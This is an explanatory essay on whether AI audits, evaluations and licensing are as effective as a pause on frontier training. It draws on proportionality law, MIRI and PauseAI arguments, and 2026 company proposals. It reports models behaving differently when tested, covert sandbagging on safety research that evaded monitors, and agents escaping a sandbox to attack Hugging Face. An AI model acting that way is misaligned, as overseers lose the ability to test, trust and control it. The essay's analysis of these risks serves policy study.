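# Can unproven audits and evaluations replace an AI pause?

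## The question: when is a milder measure "equally effective"?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. Governments fear that someone will use one of these systems to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that its developer will lose control of it. To reduce these risks, a government can halt the training of stronger models or let it continue under milder measures such as licences, audits and evaluations.

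Both courses had prominent advocates by the end of 2026. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wanted her party to open the new Congress with "a pause on advanced AI development". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law that would rely on testing, auditing and outside evaluators, along with limits on the speed of development.

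A pause restricts developers far more than a testing rule does. Under many legal systems, a government should not impose a heavy restriction where a lighter one would work equally well. It is hard to say whether licences, audits and evaluations would work as well as a pause, because nobody has shown how often they catch a dangerous system.

### The necessity test

The rule comes from proportionality review, which courts in Germany, Israel, South Africa, the European Union and elsewhere use to decide whether a government may limit a right. A court asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim and whether it can advance that aim at all (suitability). It also asks whether a milder measure would serve the aim equally well (necessity), and weighs what the public gains against what the restricted people lose (balancing).

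A restriction fails the necessity test only if some alternative would advance its purpose at least as well and limit the right less (Ondřejek and Horák 2024, *Proportionality during Times of Crisis*). Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, a chapter of his book on proportionality, gives an example from Germany's Constitutional Court. Food regulations banned certain rice-based candies containing cocoa powder so that shoppers would not buy them by mistake. The court found that a warning label would protect shoppers just as well while limiting the right less.

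A milder measure that works almost as well does not meet the strict form of the test. Suppose a licensing scheme would prevent nine in ten of the disasters that a pause would prevent, with a hundredth of the burden. The pause would still be necessary, because no alternative matches it. The scheme's lower burden would matter at the balancing step, where the government might well lose.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, applied the test to AI after a series of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office. They call a measure necessary if there is "no less restrictive yet equally effective means" of reaching its objective. They compared evaluations only with other evaluations, not with pauses. Their example covers three methods of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software.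 The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the stretch of code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench comes closer to the working conditions of a security expert, and CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. None made another redundant, since each could reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others could reach more cheaply.

They also found that no single metric can rank evaluations by effectiveness. One test may give better information about one part of a risk and worse information about another, and results change with details such as sampling. When the evidence can't settle which test is better, a regulator has to make a normative judgement about whether the remaining differences matter. If they are negligible, the tests may count as equally effective. These findings concern three tests of a single skill. Ranking a whole set of tests against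 a halt to training is much harder, and Mougan and colleagues list even the easier comparison as an open research problem.

EU institutions have to respect proportionality. An American court would probably review a pause under the looser rational-basis test, which roughly requires a law to be a reasonable means to a legitimate end. In the United States, necessity is therefore mainly a standard for political argument.

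### Pauses, evaluations, audits and licences

A pause is a halt, for a set time or until some condition holds, to training or releasing AI systems above some capability level. A small example came in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns basic abilities from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

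Anthropic's delay is voluntary and binds only Anthropic, while a government's pause would bind every firm in its territory and could last far longer. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday call for a stop of about ten years. Under their plan, chipmakers would switch to chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

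Whether a milder measure is equally effective depends partly on what a government wants from a pause. Anthropic wanted a pause to provide time. If the aim is to let safety research catch up, testing alone cannot be equally effective, because no evaluation provides time, however good it is. If the aim is to keep dangerous models out of use, a test that reliably identified them could work as well as a pause while letting harmless models through.

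An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. HonestCyberEval, for example, gives a model so much help that one that fails is unlikely to manage a real attack, while success is only a weak sign of danger. Treating failure as a sign of safety assumes that the model was trying. Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators start with cheap tests like this and require more expensive ones when the results are unclear or worrying.

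An audit is an outside body's check of a developer's systems, safeguards or claims. Auditors may run evaluations, but they can also examine evidence that testing the model would not reveal, such as incident reports. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with some access to its internal systems and staff. The journalist Jacek Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit entails. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

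Under licensing, a developer may train or release a system only with an authority's permission. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, would in practice create a licensing scheme despite its title. As Wilkins describes the draft, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure.

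Unlike a tester, a licensing authority can refuse permission, but it needs a way to tell which models to refuse. The Decoder reported that Amodei has compared AI licensing to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose inspections an aircraft must pass before it flies. But aviation inspectors draw on a century of crash investigations, and nobody has a comparable record for models that could cause a catastrophe.

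A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in October 2026 would let the government block models, but only if tests or some other source revealed the danger. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, provided the foreseeable harm exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. If the evaluators missed the danger and the department didn't learn of it some other way, the model would stay in service. A general licence, which the bill stops short of, would have the same weakness. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*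 describes a broader version from the following month, in which regulators could also block training runs and internal use, but they too would act on what government testers or licensed third parties had found.

An authority could of course refuse every permit until better tests exist. That would be a pause under another name.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the voluntary cooperation of developers, but it is not a regulator and has no power to refuse a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of any power to halt deployment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) has a similar doubt about the American companies, which already test their models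 before release and bring in third parties to do the same. He sees no guarantee that a bad result would stop anything.

### An alarm that nobody has tried with smoke

Suppose a town decides a hostel is a fire risk. It can close the hostel or let it stay open with smoke alarms. The owner says alarms would protect guests just as well. How much the town should trust this claim depends on what anyone knows about the alarms.

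Suppose the maker tested the alarm in a hundred fires and it sounded in seventy. The town then knows that the alarm works less well than closure, so it is not an equally effective alternative, whatever its other merits.

Or the maker may have tested the alarm in a hundred fires, in rooms much like the hostel's, and found that it always sounded early enough for everyone to get out. Nobody has tested it in a fire at the hostel itself, but it probably works about as well as closure, and the remaining doubt is the ordinary kind that comes with any prediction.

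Or somebody has only pressed the test button, which shows that the battery and horn work. Nobody has tested the sensor with smoke, so the alarm may be excellent or useless, and the town has no estimate of how well it detects smoke.

People easily mistake the untried alarm for one that has been tested. A neighbour who says "there is no evidence that it works" comes close to treating it as having failed its trials, while the owner who says "it has never let us down" treats it as having passed. In law, uncertainty about an alternative ordinarily counts against the government, but Ondřejek and Horák argue that in an emergency it should count against those who challenge the restriction.

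Researchers can roughly check some narrow evaluations against known answers, such as the software flaws a model ought to find. But to decide whether audits and evaluations can replace a pause, we need to know how often a whole regime of them would stop a model capable of catastrophe. The evidence on that is closer to showing that the tests run than that they would catch such a model. Nobody has a stock of catastrophic models to try the tests on, and nobody should want one.

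AI also raises a difficulty that fire does not, because a model may behave differently when it is being inspected. Krywko reported that when researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models identical tasks and varied only who appeared to be asking, the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they recognise the person, as older ones sometimes did. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, would be a bigger problem for evaluations, because a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

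All this leaves out detection power, the probability that a test or audit flags a system that is dangerous. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a test that passes every model is right 99% of the time but has no detection power. A long run of models that passed their tests and did no harm is therefore weak evidence that the tests work, because we would see the same run if the tests were worthless and dangerous models were rare.

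A miss occurs when the test or audit passes a dangerous system as safe. A false alarm about a harmless system delays the developer and costs it money. A miss mostly harms other people, and that harm may be irreversible.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when a measure is in force. Under milder measures, it comes from dangerous models that audits and evaluations miss and from developers who evade the rules. A pause also leaves residual risk, from existing models and from developers beyond the government's reach. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act required the residual risk of a "high-risk" system to be "acceptable". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the accompanying duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" as unworkable and too vague to be proportionate.

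The reliability discount is the amount by which one reduces a measure's claimed effectiveness because the claim is unproven. For example, a developer might claim, without offering any trials as evidence, that its tests would catch nearly every dangerous model, and a regulator might plan as if they would catch half. That figure is a judgement, and another regulator could defend a fifth or zero. A measure's dependability is the share of the risk it can be expected to prevent in practice, after applying this discount and allowing for weak enforcement.

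A pause also rests on the claim that models can't do harm if nobody trains them. This is true, but no government has yet made a whole industry comply with a pause on frontier AI.

One view is that an unproven measure should get no credit in the necessity test, so the case for a pause stands until someone shows that the alternatives can detect danger. Another is that testing is enough, provided that developers and governments agree in advance which results would make them stop. Others hold that a pause is no more dependable than the alternatives, because nobody has shown that a government could enforce one.

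## The view that unproven tests cannot stand in for a pause

Much of the work behind this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The campaign group PauseAI argues along similar lines. In the terms of the necessity test, their argument runs:

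1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do harm that nobody can undo, up to human extinction.
2. A milder measure can replace a pause only if it would prevent as much of that harm.
3. Nobody has shown that evaluations or audits would prevent as much.
4. So evaluations and audits do not yet count as a replacement, and the pause remains necessary.

The third premise is only that evidence is lacking, and an unproven test may still work, just as an untried smoke alarm may. The conclusion also depends on the first premise. A government that wrongly trusts a weak test may never be able to correct the mistake, while one that pauses needlessly can start again later. Doubt about a test should therefore count against it. A needless pause also does lasting harm, since some people would die waiting for medicines that better AI might have found, but people who hold this view think that harm is far smaller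 than the harm from trusting a weak test.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the first premise mainly to the loss of human control over AI. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or economic collapse, but might not recover from an AI system that escaped human control and kept people from regaining it. As evidence that the danger is serious, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These estimates are guesses about something that has never happened, but the argument would still hold if they were much lower.

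### Why a passed test proves little

The technical support for the third premise comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both worked at MIRI, and Peter Barnett later helped write the draft treaty. They start from the fact that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Breaking into a computer during a test shows that a model has that ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't bring it out.

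Barnett and Thiergart cite a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When Google security researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and software that surround a model, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who relied on the first result would have underrated the model by a factor of at least 14. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when testers have got the most out of a model, so no test result sets an upper bound on what it can do.

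To assess the risk of people misusing a model, testers don't need an upper bound on what it can do, but they must be better than attackers at finding its abilities. A developer can help by giving them a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). This advantage lasts only while attackers can't get the same access, so it disappears if a hostile state steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats, but they accepted that better ones could work in principle. So for misuse, the third premise describes the evidence so far and could become false.

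Forecasting dangerous abilities is harder. Developers look for precursors, weaker skills that should appear first, and if they find none, they keep scaling up until the next test. This fails if the precursor and the dangerous ability both appear between tests, either in quick succession or together, for example because one improvement in training produces both. Developers also can't test a model until they have trained it, which is too late if the model could do damage during training or inside the company. A pause on training would have prevented the model from existing.

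When testers evaluate an autonomous system, they are competing against the model. A misaligned model might use its abilities better than any tester could, or might sandbag, deliberately doing badly on a test. Fine-tuning can draw out skills that people have examples of, but there are no examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Some researchers use honeypots, staged situations in which a model could misbehave without apparent risk of being caught. These can expose a misaligned model, but passing one doesn't show that a model is safe, because a misaligned model that recognises the trap will behave well. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, on covert sandbagging: "we would likely be unable to catch it."

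The case against relying on tests is therefore strongest for loss of control, where Scher and colleagues also think the harm would be irreversible. It is weaker for misuse on both counts.

Barnett and Thiergart did not call for an immediate pause. They wanted testing to continue and outside auditors to have the same access to models as developers, though they doubted that audits would fix the basic limits of evaluations. They also asked developers to set red lines (results that trigger a halt) much more conservatively than they would need to if tests were reliable. They admitted that they had no adequate answer to what should replace evaluations as the main guarantee of safety.

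### Declare the assumptions, justify them, or stop

In a slightly earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, the same researchers proposed a rule for regulators based on these doubts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list ten assumptions that a developer makes when it infers from test results that a model is safe. Three are about the model being tested, and the other seven are about later models. Testers usually can't run the dangerous task itself, so they use a harmless proxy task.

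| What the safety claim assumes | Could a developer justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| **The existing model** | |
| Testers have thought of every way it could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous systems |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous one | Potentially for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
| Testers have brought out its full abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
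| **Future models** | |
| Testers have thought of every new way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot arise without the precursors | No |
| Testers have brought out the full precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
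| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No |
| Testers track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record |

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish the assumptions and the reasons for them, and outside experts would review them. Regulators could stop development if a test revealed danger, or if the developer's justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart describe this as a practical step towards transparency, but their own verdicts in the table imply that a regulator who applied it strictly in 2024 would have had to halt frontier development at once.

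According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several developers now refer in their safety frameworks to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The update also cites an OECD review of 20 organisations, few of which published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented safeguards matched real outcomes.

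Safety cases can depend on hidden assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case meant to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, and finds that the argument relied on assumptions about human oversight of the model. According to the paper, there is also no known safety case showing that a model is harmless in any setting because it is aligned.

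Broader expert opinion has moved little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, describes evaluation awareness as part of a major practical obstacle to safety testing. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure that Astra had done worse on work framed as safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

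Some evidence goes against this view. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real past conversations with the users' identities removed, has a new model write the next reply, and audits the replies. Testers no longer have to imagine every failure in advance, so the method relies less on the first assumption in the table. But it works least well for models that use tools, which are the ones most able to act on their own, and ordinary conversations are unlikely to reveal rare catastrophic behaviour. Tests may also exaggerate danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations overstate or understate the risk, because they usually test single tools, while real weapons work involves many steps.

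### What the campaigners ask for

PauseAI (2024) demands a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would approve large training runs and new deployments, using independent testers to look for dangerous abilities. However, PauseAI warns that relying fully on evaluations "is not enough".

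PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives the condition for resuming training in one place as a broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and in another as provably safe AI. Scientists often agree on things they can't prove, so a pause could end much sooner under the first wording. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow training to resume.

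MIRI's treaty would limit training by computing power. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The threshold for the ban is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so the ban would cover models that companies had already built. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body could also test new models to update the limits. A developer could not exceed the limits by passing a test, although the body could authorise some specialised runs, such as medical ones.

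Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. They also reject waiting for a clearer warning, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of its successors. For the same reason, the annotated treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, advises governments against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open. As a fallback, however, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours first building the legal and technical means to stop, which it calls an "Off Switch", and halting later.

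The treaty proposal would lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had a record of success spanning years and experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. It also mentions strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. It leaves the details open and says this could take decades.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The prohibition would not cover weaker systems. Even a perfect test would meet only the first condition, since the public might still reject a superintelligence that experts considered safe.

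None of the three names a test result that would end the pause. Holly Elmore, writing from the PauseAI side in *Pause World*, argues that most people who understand frontier models now work for or depend on the companies that build them, while academics publish on models that are a year or more out of date. She wants a pause to give independent scientists time to catch up and reach their own consensus. She leaves open whether alignment is possible at all.

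### No credit, or some

The claim that unproven tests "do not count" has a strict form, in which an unproven measure counts for nothing, and a graded form, in which it counts for its expected effect, however uncertain.

Suppose a regulator thinks a set of tests is equally likely to catch 90% or 10% of dangerous models. Under the graded form of the view, the regulator credits the tests with the expected 50%, and under the strict form with nothing. If a pause would prevent 80% of the risk, the tests fall short under either form, so the case for a pause often doesn't need the strict form. The choice of form matters if evasion would cut the pause's effect to 40%, because the tests would then do better than the pause under the graded form. A regulator who gave the tests no credit because they were unproven would have to explain why an equally untried pause deserved more.

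*Declare and Justify* argues that nobody may cite test results as proof of safety without justified assumptions. But Barnett and Thiergart still want the tests, because a bad result is informative even when a good one isn't. Their advice to set red lines more conservatively treats tests as weak instruments that still give some warning.

The graded form of this view better reflects how evidence works. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones and passes every harmless one. A model that passes still has about a 1 in 19 chance of being dangerous. The test has nearly halved the risk, which is useful, but few people would accept a 1 in 19 chance of a catastrophe.

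Critics object that no technology could meet a strict demand for proof of safety. Engineers did not prove that airliners were safe before the first one flew. Finke, who supports limits on AI, notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that many AI developers consider provable safety intractable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes stopping a project at each checkpoint until its staff can make a robust safety case, but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone trains them. If so, developers would have to train such a model before they could produce the proof required to train it.

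People who hold this view reply that the standard should depend on how severe the harm would be. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. The loss of control that MIRI fears may also leave nobody to learn from it, unlike a plane crash, which investigators can study.

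This is a good answer to the complaint that the demand is excessive, but it gives up the strict form of the demand. Nuclear regulators accept a reactor when its calculated risk is low enough, without requiring proof that it can never fail. Severity justifies a very high standard, but one that a measure could in principle meet. MIRI's conditions, a record of success and expert agreement, set such a standard, but PauseAI's demand for provable safety does not.

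In the example above, a test would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous models to bring the risk from a passed model down to about one in 9,000. To show by trial alone that a test was that good, with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need to run it on about 3,000 dangerous models without a miss. So the critics are right that trials can't supply the evidence, which would have to come from understanding how models work. Finke's example is a capable model whose outputs researchers could explain completely in terms of concepts that people understand. No one knows how long that would take, or whether researchers could do it without training stronger models.

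Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse. If the limits lapsed, developers could resume training without having shown that it was safe.

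## The view that testing with agreed stopping conditions is enough

Finke would limit training first and let governments relax the limits later. Several leaders of AI companies, and some outside researchers, would instead let training continue under a conditional pause, an agreement made in advance to stop if a test result crosses a stated line. This is milder than an immediate pause because nobody has to stop until that happens.

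### Five steps to a coordinated pause

In 2023 evaluations for dangerous abilities were new, and developers had no agreed response if one of them found something. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
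2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the dangerous capabilities and put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

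"Fail" has an odd meaning here, since a model fails by succeeding at something dangerous.

The third step matters most for competition. Without it, a company that finds a danger in its own model falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason not to look hard. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, or all hire the same auditor and stop if any one model failed. The fourth option is a law requiring them to test and pause. Agreements between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law, but an auditor that passes on the results could ease that problem.

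In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It is hard to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous capabilities. They leave open how to balance these aims.

### Why wait for a trigger?

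Suppose developers train ten generations of models and only the ninth could cause a catastrophe. A pause today would give up eight harmless generations to avoid the ninth, while a conditional pause would allow those eight and still stop the ninth if the test catches it.

In 2023, supporters also argued that a later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study. They thought it would be easier to agree on, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. It might also last longer, because the political will to stop should grow as evidence of danger becomes easier to see. Supporters worried that an immediate pause would let less cautious developers catch up, or that progress would jump when it ended, and they thought a later pause would reduce both problems.

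They conceded that an immediate pause is simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to start too late. To avoid stopping too late, they would set the trigger early. One suggested trigger was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. The safety margin is the remaining fifth of the subtasks, which such a model still couldn't do. That margin disappears if a single upgrade takes a model from well below the trigger to well past the danger point, and Barnett and Thiergart said nobody could rule that out.

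A conditional pause that keeps only most of the protection of an immediate pause is not an equally effective alternative, just as the licensing scheme that prevents nine disasters in ten is not. People who expect a conditional pause to last longer and attract wider support are in effect claiming that it protects at least as well as an immediate one. That is a prediction about politics, and in 2023 they had no case to test it on.

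### Several checks instead of one

Supporters accept that any single evaluation may miss a dangerous model, but they answer that developers don't rely on just one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what a model can reach), monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and training meant to make it behave. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff in time to intervene.

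Several imperfect checks can be much more reliable together than any one of them alone. If three checks each catch 70% of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same dangerous model is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

But suppose one in five dangerous models can recognise any test and behave well in it. Each check may still catch 70% of dangerous models overall, because it catches more of the other four. The three checks together now miss about 20%, more than seven times as many as before, and ten more checks of the same kind would not bring the figure below 20%.

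How much layering helps depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. A sandbox can hold a dishonest model, while a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI says it should not rely on sandboxing alone either, which it learned in July 2026 when a swarm of its agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has measured how often all the layers would fail together against a model capable of catastrophe, so 2.7% and 20% are both possible. Layering is a good reason to trust a set of checks more than the best single check, but how much more is also unproven.

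### Testing gets better with practice

Another answer is that detection power improves only if developers build systems and test them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time if AI had been paused in 2023, as some people urged. He writes that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

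This supports the claim that researchers needed better models than those of 2023, but it is a much weaker reason to build the next generation now. If researchers still have much to learn from today's models, they can study them for some time without a successor, and a pause on training would let them. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while researchers kept studying existing ones.

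Supporters of a pause can reply that the next generation of models will misbehave in ways that today's models don't. That is probably true, but it will be just as true of the generation after that, so it is no basis for deciding when to stop.

Testers can also learn only so much from practice, because they discover that a test has missed something only when the failure shows up somewhere else. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so OpenAI could study it and tighten its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Learning this way works only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from.

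### Would the demand for proof justify any ban?

The last answer extends the objection that no technology could meet a strict demand for proof. Suppose the town closes every hostel and tells the owners they may reopen when they prove that smoke alarms protect guests as well as closure does. No alarm could meet that standard, because a closed hostel has no guests who could die in a fire. A government could defend a ban on almost any new technology in the same way. Amodei makes a milder version of this point in his November essay: "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero."

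The objection is weak against the graded form, which does not require proof. It also leaves out the balancing step. The town's ban might pass the necessity test and still fail at that step, because closing every hostel would do far more harm than the few fires it prevents.

The demand also need not extend to every technology. Alaga and Schuett think a pause may be appropriate only where remedying harm afterwards would not be enough, and few products meet that condition.

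### What the companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under government oversight. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that it is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is planned to start in early 2027.

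Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded assessors with employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

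Amodei says that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without halting training. His November essay added a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These limits go beyond testing and partly answer the objection that evaluations don't provide time. They also make the package more restrictive than testing alone, which weakens its appeal as a less burdensome alternative to a pause.

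Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In the text on OpenAI's website, he writes that the company will keep working on both problems and "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but "as needed" sets no threshold. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* describes the condition more fully. Developers would pause voluntarily when they couldn't demonstrate that they had the risks under control, and shared thresholds, outside audits and public bodies would support the arrangement.

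Pachocki also explains why he doesn't want to stop altogether. He calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

Later that month OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and include some stopping conditions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should set thresholds for how often a model recognises tests, and block any model that crosses them. An alert system should also pause a training run automatically before it leads to harm. The guidelines don't cover using models inside the company or releasing them to the public.

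OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's version would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

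### Does the stopping condition bind?

A stopping condition protects people only if the developer stops when the condition is met. Early company policies promised this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without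 comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

This clause makes some sense, but only for misuse. If attackers can already get help from a rival's model, a second model offering the same help may add little danger. A rival's reckless release does not reduce the harm that OpenAI's own model could do if it escaped control. If several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one company's dangerous model would make the others stop, whereas OpenAI's clause could let OpenAI take fewer precautions.

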